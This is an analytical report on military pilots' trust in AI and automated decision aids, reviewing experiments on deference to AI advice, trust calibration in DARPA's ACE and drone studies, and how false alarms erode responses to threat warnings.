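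Preferring the human source does not reduce accuracy when the sources are equally reliable, but it does when the AI is better. If one source is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, the better source is right in about 79% of the disagreements where exactly one of them is right. In those disagreements, operational crew who chose at the average rates in the table would pick the right picture about 73% of the time when the human was the better source, but only 63% when the AI was. The loss of accuracy in combat could be smaller or larger, because pilots rarely get an exact reliability figure and learn much about a source by working with it. These crews had worked with human controllers on real missions, so familiarity may explain part of their preference.

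### What users could see, how long they had and what was at stake

When people can see the target, they may give an AI's label very little weight. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment that an Australian team ran with 81 officer cadets in August and September 2024. Each cadet controlled a remote weapon with a mouse and watched 12 clips of actors in military scenes, each about 20 seconds long. The cadet could shoot the person who appeared or let the clip run out, but the rules allowed a shot only after "positive identification" of hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of an object-recognition AI, and some of the labels were wrong.

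Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the cadets decided correctly. The object the person held mattered much more. In one set of clips, cadets made more mistakes when the person held a camera than when the person held a rifle. The mistakes in the camera clips were decisions to shoot someone who was no threat. A correct label might have prevented some of them, and ignoring it in those cases would have been disuse rather than healthy skepticism.

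The experiment could have missed a modest effect. Even in the most precise of the four analyses, the labels' effect would have been statistically significant only if it were at least about a quarter as large as that of the rifle or camera. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets ignored the labels partly because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, and partly because people trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar system. The labels also described objects, while the cadets had to judge intent, so even a perfect label gave them only part of the information they needed.

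If direct sight explains the Australian result, people should rely on an aid more when they can see less. The nine-country experiment found a small effect in this direction. In its harder rounds, one of the aircraft's three identifying features was completely hidden, so participants could not confirm the answer by looking. They changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in these rounds than in the easier ones. The harder rounds always came last, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. Participants who had done better during practice changed their answers slightly less often, which suggests that confidence in their own identifications also matters.

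A short deadline does not by itself make people defer to an AI. The French crews had five seconds, less than in the other timed experiments, and still favored the human. But they had no other tasks during that time, and the earlier research found complacency only when people did. None of these four experiments reproduced the workload of a cockpit.

The effect of high stakes seems to depend on which mistake people fear. In the Israeli experiments, approving a bad strike could kill many civilians, and participants became more reluctant to act on the AI's advice as that danger grew. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. An officer who refuses a strike may therefore feel safer from blame than one who approves it, whatever the source of the advice.

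Other evidence on stakes is mixed. Marchand and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Lyons and Stokes with 40 people from an air base, who chose an automated aid over a human one more often as the risk increased. In 2016, Pearson and colleagues found no significant difference in a similar experiment with 126 students.

The experiments provide the least evidence about the first step of the argument, that the aid is usually right. The AI at West Point was right half the time, the Australian cadets saw deliberately wrong labels, and the French crews read a reliability figure they had never tested. Nobody in these experiments had come to depend on a good aid over months. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine had reason to believe fire warnings, and a long record of reliable warnings may affect deference more than anything these experiments varied. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin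 quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

The third step of the argument is wrong as a general rule. Military users who could not fully check an AI often kept their own answer or preferred a person's. But the experiments do not rule out that users defer to an aid with a long record of being right, which is the case the argument is about.

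### Why beyond-visual-range combat may differ

The West Point and Australian cadets could compare the AI's answer with a picture, even if part of it was hidden. A pilot fighting beyond visual range has only sensor readings and reports, which the AI may already have used. The cadets most likely resisted wrong advice because they were confident in their own judgment, and the pilot has less reason to be.

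At West Point, participants committed to an answer before they heard the AI's. In a cockpit, an aid's label may appear on the display together with the contact, so the pilot has no earlier answer to defend. Answering first may partly explain why the West Point participants rarely followed wrong advice, and the same low rate may not hold for pilots who see the label first.

Refusing advice is also more dangerous for a pilot than it was for the Israeli participants, who risked nothing personally by turning down a strike. A pilot who ignores a correct warning can be killed within a minute. If people tend to choose the option they fear less, pilots might be slow to accept "fire now" against a doubtful contact and quick to accept a warning to "turn now". This is a guess, because none of the four experiments tested advice on defensive maneuvers.

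The French experiment comes closest to combat beyond visual range because its participants included experienced fighter crew, had seconds to decide, and could not tell from the pictures which source was right. The nearest equivalent in air combat is a disagreement between an AI and the controller aboard an AWACS. Pilots might then side with the controller more often than the controller's accuracy justifies. This preference would have been dangerous in 1994, because the controllers over Iraq never told the F-15 pilots that the helicopters might be friendly.

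A pilot who distrusts the AI is not necessarily a safeguard either. Without independent evidence, that pilot is like the one who refused 30 recommendations at random, and the same share of the remaining shots will be wrong. The pilot's ability to check the advice, which is the second step of the argument, therefore matters more than the pilot's tendency to defer.

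## Calibrated trust and how it is measured in fighter pilots

A pilot who cannot check a recommendation can still judge the aid that produced it by how often it is right in similar conditions. Several research teams have measured how much fighter pilots trust a machine, but few have measured whether that trust was justified.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behavior, such as accepting a recommendation or leaving an autopilot engaged. Trustworthiness is how well the machine actually performs in the situation. Pilots may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but follow it because they have other tasks to do.

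A pilot's trust in an aid is calibrated when it matches the aid's trustworthiness, so raising trust helps only if the aid is better than the pilot thinks. If the pilot already overestimates the aid, more trust will probably lead to more commission errors. DARPA's *ACE* lists both calibrating and increasing pilots' trust in combat autonomy among the aims of the Air Combat Evolution program, but these aims conflict whenever trust is already too high. In *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, Glenn Taylor (2022) of SoarTech, a company that worked on the program, acknowledges that designers must sometimes tell the user to trust the system less.

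Besides calibration, Lee and See describe two properties of well-placed trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how far trust changes when the machine's capability changes. If an aid's accuracy rises from 60% to 95% but the pilot's estimate of it rises only from 75% to 80%, the pilot's trust has poor resolution. Specificity is whether the pilot trusts the right function at the right moment. A pilot with high functional specificity might accept an aid's missile-range estimates while doubting its identifications. With high temporal specificity, the pilot's trust would fall when jamming began and recover when it stopped.

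### Right on average and wrong in the situation

Taylor's presentation compares the aid with the pilot using a test from a 2020 paper by Okamura and Yamada. In this test, T is the pilot's estimate of the aid's chance of success, A is the aid's true chance, and S is the pilot's own chance without the aid.

- Overtrust: T > S > A. The pilot thinks the aid is better than he or she is, but it is worse.
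- Undertrust: T < S < A. The pilot thinks the aid is worse, but it is better.

A wrong estimate counts as overtrust or undertrust here only if it leads the pilot to choose the worse source.

In a hypothetical example, an aid identifies 200 contacts, half of them under jamming. It is right 95% of the time in clear conditions and 65% under jamming, for an average of 80%. A pilot without the aid would be right 75% of the time in both conditions. Each of the three pilots below has an average trust of 80% and uses the aid whenever their trust in it exceeds 75%.

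| Pilot | Trust in clear conditions | Trust under jamming | Correct identifications out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts to the conditions | 95% | 65% | 170 |
| Trusts the aid equally in both | 80% | 80% | 160 |
| Leans on the aid when jammed | 65% | 95% | 140 |

A questionnaire that measured only overall trust would rate all three pilots as perfectly calibrated, yet the pilot in the bottom row uses the aid only where it is the worse source. That pattern is plausible because jamming also degrades the pilot's own picture of the situation, and a pilot who feels lost may rely more on the aid.

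Changing the middle pilot's overall level of trust cannot fix the problem, because no single level lets the pilot get more than 160 right. Raising trust from 80% to 90% changes no decision, and lowering it to 70% makes the pilot ignore the aid everywhere and get 150 right.

A pilot needs to know when the aid works to behave like the one in the top row. Lee and See group this information into performance (the aid's record), process (how it reaches its answers) and purpose (what its designers built it for). They argue that trust based on several of these is more robust than trust based on one. When engineers retrain an identification model between flights, as Lockheed Martin's did on the F-35, its record becomes a less reliable guide because earlier results came from a different model. The pilot then depends more on knowing which signals the model uses and which emitters it has been trained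 to identify.

### What questionnaires, eye trackers and pilots' choices can miss

Researchers can use questionnaires to ask pilots about trust directly, but they often do so after the flight, so one answer covers both the times the aid was right and the times it was wrong. Memory is also unreliable, as when the airline pilots "remembered" nonexistent signs of an engine fire. General attitudes can be a poor guide to behavior. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures, compared with 18.7% for the others.

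A recent US Army experiment found a similar gap between attitudes and behavior. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 Army aviators perform four computer tasks at once in trials of about five minutes. The aviators could hand any task to automation on their own initiative or when a prompt appeared. They answered one trust questionnaire beforehand and another after each trial, and neither predicted how much they used the automation.

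The aviators also used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%. This may have been sensible, although it looks like poor resolution. By Taylor's test, they should have used both versions if an aviator handling the four tasks alone would have done worse than the 70% version. The aviators did score higher the more they used the automation. Five minutes may also have been too short for them to notice the difference in reliability, and with 17 people the researchers could have missed a modest relationship between trust and use.

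Eye trackers and heart monitors collect data throughout a flight without interrupting the pilot. Researchers often treat frequent glances at the automation as a sign of doubt, but a pilot may also look often because the display is hard to read, or stop looking because another task has become urgent. Ranes and colleagues left physiological measures out of their analysis because heart rate changes with stress of any kind.

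Recording whether the pilot accepted or overrode the advice comes closest to measuring what matters in combat, but it does not show why the pilot made that choice. A pilot who accepted the advice may have reached the same answer independently or been too busy to do anything else. The Army aviators followed prompts more often when they reported a higher workload, regardless of how much trust they reported.

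Researchers cannot assess calibration from any of these measures alone, because they also need to know how well the aid was performing at each moment. In air combat, that is often the hardest data to obtain.

### DARPA's dogfight flights

DARPA started Air Combat Evolution (ACE) in 2019. Under its plan, the AI maneuvers the aircraft in a dogfight and the pilot chooses the strategy, targets and weapons. In August 2020 an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated gun fights, according to The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights*. If an AI flies a fight better than the pilot, a pilot who takes over from it is trusting it too little, which is called undertrust.

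Researchers at the University of Iowa fitted L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors to study trust in real flight. According to The War Zone, a safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls to carry out the AI's decisions, so the pilot being evaluated experienced the flight as if the AI were flying. Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, describe an experiment with nine evaluation pilots and nine in-flight scenarios. The pilots managed a wider mission while monitoring the autonomy as it fought.

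Highland and colleagues recorded when pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they cross-checked it, and how hard they were working mentally. They identified these as possible real-time indicators of trust and validated them against conventional trust questionnaires. This was an advance because the indicators are available during the fight. But if pilots' answers don't predict their behavior, as in the Army experiment, agreement with a questionnaire is weak evidence that an indicator measures the trust that affects how pilots act.

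The L-29 experiment measured trust but not its calibration. Highland and colleagues left classifying the trust as appropriate, too high or too low to future work. A year earlier, Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) had described comparing trust with the AI's capabilities as the next step.

Taylor's slides suggest why this step is difficult. SoarTech tried a display that estimated the AI's chance of winning within the next 30 seconds, the kind of figure a calibration score needs. The estimate was hard to compute, and pilots could use it only if it was reliable. The jamming example gave the aid's true reliability, but in a dogfight somebody has to estimate it second by second.

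The program then moved to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that AI could fly it. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the Air Force Test Pilot School held a trust event in simulators in January 2023 and planned "trust-calibration flights" in the X-62A for later that year. Neither seems to have led to published results on calibration.

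In 2023 the X-62A flew the first AI-controlled dogfights against a crewed F-16, according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

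This is good evidence that the AI flew safely, but it is a poor measure of trust. If the AI gave no cause for alarm, safety pilots would have left the switch alone whether or not they trusted it. The switch was there to guard against unsafe flying, so leaving it alone did not mean that the pilot thought the AI's tactics were good. The same limits apply to this year's tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the X-62A completed 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed T-38 in eight flights.

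In later work partly funded by ACE, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested an "attention calibration system" intended to help pilots divide their attention between watching the autonomy and their other tasks. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, they report that pilots did combat-related tasks with and without the system during real air combat maneuvers, while a simulated autonomy appeared to control the aircraft. With the system, task performance and trust rose and mental workload fell.

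The pilots performed better with less effort, which is encouraging for a busy cockpit. The rise in their trust is harder to interpret, because it was an improvement if they had trusted the autonomy too little but otherwise may have been a step toward complacency. Pilots who do their other tasks better may also be watching the autonomy less, so a full test would include autonomy failures and count how many the pilots caught.

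ACE applies only partly to tactical advice because its pilots supervised a machine that was already maneuvering, and they could see and feel what it did. A pilot advised to "fire now" at a contact beyond visual range has to decide before there is any action to observe.

### Trust in a drone's confidence score

Scielzo and Lin (2025) tested something closer to this kind of advice in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust when Controlling Collaborative Combat*. Half of their 28 participants were military pilots averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and the other half had little or no flying experience. Each person flew an F-16 simulator through four missions against enemy air defenses while directing four drones from a tablet in the cockpit. Each mission lasted up to 15 minutes and contained five contacts, some real targets and some decoys.

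Software combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score from 0 to 100% for each contact. Under the rules, participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could open each drone's data to check the combined score. The experimenters made the score misleading for some contacts. After each decision, participants learned from a message whether the contact had been a target or a decoy.

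Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet, which blinked after 45 seconds without a rating. The averages below give extra weight to ratings made soon after one of those messages.

| Mission | Scores for contacts 1–3 | Scores for contacts 4–5 | Share of scores right | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Right | Right | 100% | 3.82 for missions 2 and 3 together |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | 60% | |
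| 1 | Wrong | Right | 40% | 2.37 for missions 1 and 4 together |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | 0% | |

The order of right and wrong scores comes from the paper's description of its results. Its design table gives a different order for missions 3 and 4, with every score wrong in mission 3. If the table were correct, participants would have put high trust in an aid that was never right, so the table is probably wrong.

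Participants' trust clearly responded to the accuracy of the recommendations. They also followed more recommendations and classified more contacts correctly in missions 2 and 3. The better classification is partly automatic, because a participant who follows a correct recommendation classifies the contact correctly.

Scielzo and Lin conclude that accuracy early in a mission determined pilots' trust for the rest of it. Trust in mission 3 did not differ significantly from trust in mission 2, even though the last two scores in mission 3 were wrong. Trust in mission 1 was not significantly higher than in mission 4, even though the last two scores in mission 1 were right. In Lee and See's terms, this is low temporal specificity. If jamming made a previously accurate aid unreliable, a pilot might keep trusting it.

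The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the comparison uses trust averaged over whole missions. The first three contacts influenced those averages more than the last two, so trust could have fallen sharply at the fourth contact without changing the average much. Mission 3 also had one more correct score than mission 1, so the order was not the only difference between them. A plot of trust after each contact would be better evidence.

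Each new mission seemed to reset participants' trust. Scielzo and Lin think the aid's unpredictability may explain this, and they expect earlier experience to matter more with an aid that is consistently good or bad. A squadron would presumably field only a consistently good aid, so its pilots' trust may not reset in this way.

Trust was higher when the scores were more accurate, but the study did not measure calibration. The scores were right 80% of the time in missions 2 and 3 and 20% of the time in missions 1 and 4. If a rating of 1 meant 0% and a rating of 5 meant 100%, the trust averages would correspond to about 70% and 34%. Participants would then have slightly undertrusted the good aid and overtrusted the bad one. But nobody told them to use the scale that way, so the conversion is only a guess.

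Participants' behavior could have provided a better measure. Scielzo and Lin could have compared how often participants followed right and wrong scores for each contact, but they report compliance only by mission. They also don't report how often participants opened the individual drones' data, which would show whether distrust led people to check the evidence or to refuse the advice without checking.

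The study's results also depended on how trust was measured. Ratings made during missions were not significantly related to compliance or accuracy, while a questionnaire after each mission was moderately related to both. The two kinds of self-report had a correlation of 0.59, so they shared only about a third of their variation. Heart rate differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation around the messages that revealed the truth. A small change after news of success or failure could reflect surprise as easily as trust. The researchers also lost much of the wrist sensor data to technical problems.

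### Whether one faulty drone spoils trust in the rest

A pilot directing several drones needs trust that is specific to each one. In earlier laboratory studies, one unreliable machine lowered people's trust in the reliable ones beside it, which researchers call the pull-down effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a test of this effect by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some retired, each flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator. They monitored four drones for errors, reported odd behavior and picked one to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included a faulty drone, and in the other two all the drones worked perfectly.

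The faulty drone increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other drones. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no clear difference.

This is evidence of functional specificity, though with 13 pilots the researchers could have missed a modest pull-down effect. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was small and that the result needed replication. The pilots' task included watching each drone for errors, which made the drones easier to tell apart. A pilot who sees only one fused track built from all four drones' sensors may not know which drone is at fault. The study tested whether pilots trusted the right drones but did not establish whether they trusted them the right amount.

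### A route planner and four Mirage pilots

A French team came closest to measuring calibration directly. In *Make automation G.R.E.A.T (again)*, Donnot, Hauret and colleagues (2022) put four Mirage 2000 pilots in a simulator with PathOptim, software that plans routes around air defenses. The pilots had to cross hostile territory below 10,000 feet, bomb a target on time and return. PathOptim offered a green route that avoided missile coverage as far as possible, a faster red route that might pass through it, and an amber compromise between the two.

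New missile sites appeared during the flight, and pilots had to ask PathOptim to recalculate. The researchers also added a threat that PathOptim could not account for, soldiers with rocket launchers. They had told the pilots about the software's limits. They then replayed each mission, including the pilots' eye movements and radio calls, and classified each event by comparing what the pilot did with whether PathOptim could help.

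| Classification | What the pilot did |
|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | Used PathOptim when it was helpful |
| Undertrust ("defiance") | Asked for a new route but did not follow it, although it would have helped |
| Undertrust ("distrust") | Neither asked for a route nor followed one, although it would have helped |
| Overtrust | Failed to ask for a recalculation when one was needed, or asked for one when PathOptim could not help |

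All four pilots bombed the target and survived. They relied on PathOptim to a similar extent, following its routes for 62% to 73% of their flying time, but the share of events that showed appropriate trust ranged from 33% to 82%. As in the jamming example, people can rely on an aid about equally overall but differ greatly in how well they choose when to use it.

The percentages are rough because each pilot had only six to 13 events. With six events, reclassifying one changes a pilot's result by 17 percentage points. The classification is also based on what pilots did, which is only an indirect measure of their trust. A pilot who did not ask for a new route may have trusted the old one too much, but may equally have been busy or unaware of the new missile site.

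Donnot and colleagues report that appropriate trust tended to increase with the number of events, and therefore with use. Pilots may have learned when PathOptim was useful. But the events included every extra time a pilot chose to use it, and many of those probably counted as appropriate trust, so the pilots who used it most would score higher even if nobody learned anything.

### Which studies measured calibration

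| Study | What the researchers measured | Trust or calibration |
|---|---|---|
| L-29 flights, Highland and colleagues | Disengagement, cross-checking, workload and questionnaires | Trust only |
| Attention system, Smith and Schnell | Trust, gaze, workload and task performance | Change in trust, without showing whether it became better placed |
| Drone confidence scores, Scielzo and Lin | Trust ratings and compliance at different levels of accuracy | Whether trust followed accuracy, but not whether its level was right |
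| Faulty drone, reported by Dolan | Trust in reliable and unreliable drones | Specificity only |
| PathOptim, Donnot and colleagues | Use of the aid when it could and could not help | Calibration, inferred from the behavior of four pilots |

Participants in all these studies had less to lose than a pilot in combat. Lee and See's definition of trust requires the person to be vulnerable, but the simulator participants were in no physical danger, and the L-29 carried a safety pilot. Real danger could make pilots more cautious about an aid or more willing to follow it, and none of these experiments can show which.

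Feedback is also much scarcer in combat. Scielzo and Lin's participants learned the truth about each contact almost at once, while a pilot who fires beyond visual range may never learn whether the identification was right. Even with perfect feedback, a pilot would need about 87 contacts under jamming to estimate the aid's reliability in the jamming example (65%) to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Few pilots will see that many, so their trust will have to rest on pooled records from test teams and squadrons, sorted by the conditions in which the aid was operating.

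## False alarms and declining response to threat warnings

A system's high overall accuracy can mislead pilots about how reliable its warnings are. The system can judge almost every contact correctly and still give mostly false warnings, because harmless contacts usually far outnumber threats.

### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose that 1 contact in 100 is a threat, and that a warning system flags 95% of threats and 5% of harmless contacts. Out of 10,000 contacts, the system correctly flags 95 of the 100 threats and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless contacts. The pilot gets 590 warnings, and only about 16% of them are true.

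Bayes' rule does the same calculation for any set of figures:

P(threat, given a warning) = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

b is the base rate (the share of contacts that are threats), h is the share of threats the system catches, and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless contacts it flags). The numerator represents true warnings and the denominator represents all warnings. In the example, the fraction is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 0.16.

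Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of warnings that are true from 16% to about 49%. Catching every threat while leaving the false-alarm rate at 5% would raise it only to 17%. For 90% of warnings to be true, the system could flag no more than about one in 940 harmless contacts.

The original system classifies 95% of all contacts correctly, but 84% of its warnings are false. The absence of a warning is far more reliable, since only five of the 9,410 contacts it does not flag are threats.

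The share of warnings that are true depends as much on the base rate of threats as on the false-alarm rate. The table shows this share for a system that catches 95% of threats.

| Share of contacts that are threats | 5% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% |

A pilot who flies peacetime patrols where 1 contact in 1,000 is a threat might learn that nearly all warnings are false. If war raises the share of threats to 1 in 10, about two-thirds of the same system's warnings are true, so the pilot's habit of discounting them becomes dangerous.

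### Responding to a warning and staying calm without one

The cry-wolf effect is a weaker or slower response to true warnings after many false ones. It concerns what people do when a warning sounds, not how closely they watch for danger when the system is silent.

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) names these two responses compliance, the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, and reliance, the tendency not to act while there is no alert. Since "reliance" also has a broader meaning, "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second.

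In principle, compliance with warnings should depend on how often they are true, and reliance on silence should depend on how often silence correctly indicates that nothing is wrong. False alarms should then reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance on silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range, which it did in 40 of 80 trials.

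One group had no aid, and another had a spoken alert that was always right. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One aid's only errors were false alarms, and the other's were missed failures. The researchers told the students which error to expect.

| Aid | Alerts that were right | Silences that were right | Average response time to a failure after a true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
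| None | | | 0.91 seconds (without an alert) |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.37 seconds |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took almost twice as long to respond to a true alert as students with no aid took to notice the failure themselves. They still responded to 93% of true alerts, and accepted 35% of the false ones. The cry-wolf effect was mostly a delay, probably because the students checked the gauge first. They were also worse than the unaided group at telling failures from normal readings, so they would have been better off without the aid.

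The effects of misses matched the theory's prediction. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts immediately and kept watching the gauge when the aid was silent, catching 95% of the failures it missed. Their joystick tracking suffered as a result.

False alarms, however, damaged both behaviors. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms could safely have ignored the gauge when the aid was silent, and they had been told enough to know this. Yet they tracked much worse during silence than students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to see the whole system as faulty. Students may also have been checking the gauge during silence so they could judge the next alert faster.

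The groups had only eight students each. The false-alarm group also heard nine times as many alerts as the miss group, so some of the damage may have come from the interruptions themselves. But eye tracking in a related experiment with simulated drone flights, reported in Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, supports the same conclusion. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew people's eyes toward the raw data and away from their other tasks.

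The effect of false alarms on other tasks is less certain than their effect on compliance. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a flight-like tracking task while a cockpit traffic display warned them of conflicts. As false alerts increased, the pilots complied less, but their tracking improved, possibly because they paid less attention to the display. In Colcombe's dissertation, aids with more false alarms made both tracking and working memory worse. False alarms could therefore distract a fighter pilot from the radar picture, or cause no distraction because the pilot has started ignoring the warnings.

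### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for the cry-wolf effect in real air traffic control. They examined radar tracks around 497 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close together, at five US facilities that control aircraft between airports. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course or altitude, and how soon.

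Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more true ones or respond to them later, and their aircraft did not come too close together more often.

Controllers were already watching the aircraft, which probably explains the difference from the laboratory. They often acted before the alert sounded, so it gave them little new information. Dixon's students, by contrast, had to turn from one demanding task to a gauge that took effort to read. Controllers can also more easily excuse a false conflict alert when they see two aircraft converging and know that one is about to turn. The proportion of false alerts cannot explain the difference, since 44% of the alerts from Dixon's false-alarm-prone aid were false.

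However, the five facilities would still have looked alike if false alerts had slowed all controllers equally. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a modest effect.

Other control centers have had much higher rates of false or nuisance alerts. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in US en-route control were nuisances. The estimates relied partly on how controllers responded, so they may have counted some valid alerts as nuisances because controllers ignored them. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over 11 months to be false. Two true alerts were too few to measure whether controllers there still responded to real conflicts.

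A fighter pilot is in the same position as the controllers when an AI warns about a contact the pilot has been following for a minute. The pilot may have begun to react before the warning, and can see why it sounded even if it is false. The controllers' good record offers little reassurance about warnings of a missile from behind, because the pilot has had nothing to watch and may have no time to check.

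### False missile warnings on combat aircraft

In 2005 the US Army sent 68 helicopters and small transport planes to the Middle East region with the new Common Missile Warning System (CMWS), which detected approaching heat-seeking missiles and released flares automatically. The system gave so many false alarms that the Army stopped using it, according to *Advanced Threat Infrared Countermeasures/Common Missile Warning System (ATIRCM/CMWS)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). The Army let crews use it again after more training, and monitored it closely.

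DOT&E (2004) reports that the Army had already tested the system in November 2003 against simulated missiles and known sources of false alarms, and had learned which of these sources could trigger it. Crews can learn to expect these false alarms, but training does not stop the system from wasting flares on them.

The Army therefore also changed the software to concentrate on a shorter list of missiles that crews were likely to meet in the current fighting. DOT&E suggested a similar change to a radar warning receiver on special operations aircraft, with a threat library tailored to each theater. Narrowing the list can reduce false alarms without improving the sensor, but it leaves the crew less protected against a weapon that planners did not expect. The F-35 that failed to identify a Russian radar in 2022 may have had a similar gap in its library.

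The clearest example of false alarms in a fighter is the F-35's Distributed Aperture System, a set of infrared cameras around the aircraft that also watches for missiles. In 2013 tests, it often falsely reported missiles when the F-35 or another aircraft in its formation released flares. DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* concluded that this made the warning system "ineffective" and reduced the pilot's situational awareness. The next year's edition found that high false-alarm rates and false tracks persisted in later software.

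Pilots release flares when they think a missile is coming, so one pilot's flares could have set off false alarms in other cockpits just when a real missile was most likely.

POGO's *F-35 Continues to Stumble* reports that pilots turned off some sensor and computer inputs because of false targets, unstable images and too much information, and relied instead on simpler displays or the traditional instrument panel. POGO, a watchdog group, has long criticized the F-35, and its account does not separate the effect of false alarms from that of the other problems. All these reports describe the aircraft during development, so they are not evidence of how well the current version works.

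The official reports record false alarms and what the services did about them. These alarms were serious enough at least once to make an air arm withdraw a warning system. The reports do not record how quickly crews responded to true warnings before and after, so they cannot be used to measure the cry-wolf effect in combat.

Crews also need to know when a missile warner might miss a threat. In 2006, DOT&E recommended ensuring that crews who relied on another warner, the AAR-47, understood a limitation that could seriously weaken its detection in certain environments. In those environments, a crew that trusted the warner's silence could have missed a real attack.

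### Setting the threshold when a miss can kill

A designer can use the earlier rule for firing thresholds to decide when the system should warn, which is when the probability of a threat exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm, such as wasted flares or a lost shot, and M is the harm from a miss. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the system should warn at a probability of 1%. A contact that barely sets off the warning will be harmless 99 times out of 100. Designers of automatic ground-collision avoidance face the same tradeoff, since a threshold low enough to prevent every crash also causes needless activations.

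This calculation assumes that the pilot responds to every warning. If false alarms make the pilot respond less, a lower threshold can leave more threats unanswered. The next example uses the same two thresholds as the invented identification aid in the first section, but now 1 contact in 100 is a threat. The pilot's response rates are also invented.

| Out of 10,000 contacts, 100 of them threats | Low threshold | High threshold |
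|---|---|---|
| Threats the system catches | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 396 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 5% | 17% |
| Share of true warnings the pilot acts on | 60% | 90% |
| Threats the pilot acts on | 57 | 72 |

The low threshold catches 15 more threats than the high one, but the pilot acts on 15 fewer. The pilot would act on more threats with the low threshold only by responding to at least 76% of its true warnings. A designer therefore has to measure how pilots respond at each threshold, as well as how often the sensor is right. The better threshold may also differ between peace and war, because the base rate of threats does.

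In a laboratory experiment, 60 students controlled the quality of a simulated chemical product while doing arithmetic, with no way to check the alarms. When a low alarm threshold meant that only 43% of alarms were true, many students ignored a good share of them. With a higher threshold, 69% were true and every student acted on all of them. The higher threshold led to the fewest missed faults overall, even though the alarm itself missed more.

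The students lost as many points for missing a fault as for reacting to a false alarm. When only 43% of alarms were true, they would have lost the fewest points by ignoring every alarm, so some of the neglect was sensible. A pilot has far more to lose by ignoring a missile and would probably respond to more of the doubtful warnings. The experiment shows that making an alarm more sensitive can make the team less sensitive, but designers can't use it to set a missile warner's threshold.

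### Graded warnings

A graded warning system uses more than one threshold as a simple way to show confidence. It might give a "caution" when a threat is possible and an "alarm" when one is likely. This keeps the extra detections from the low threshold without making every warning sound equally urgent.

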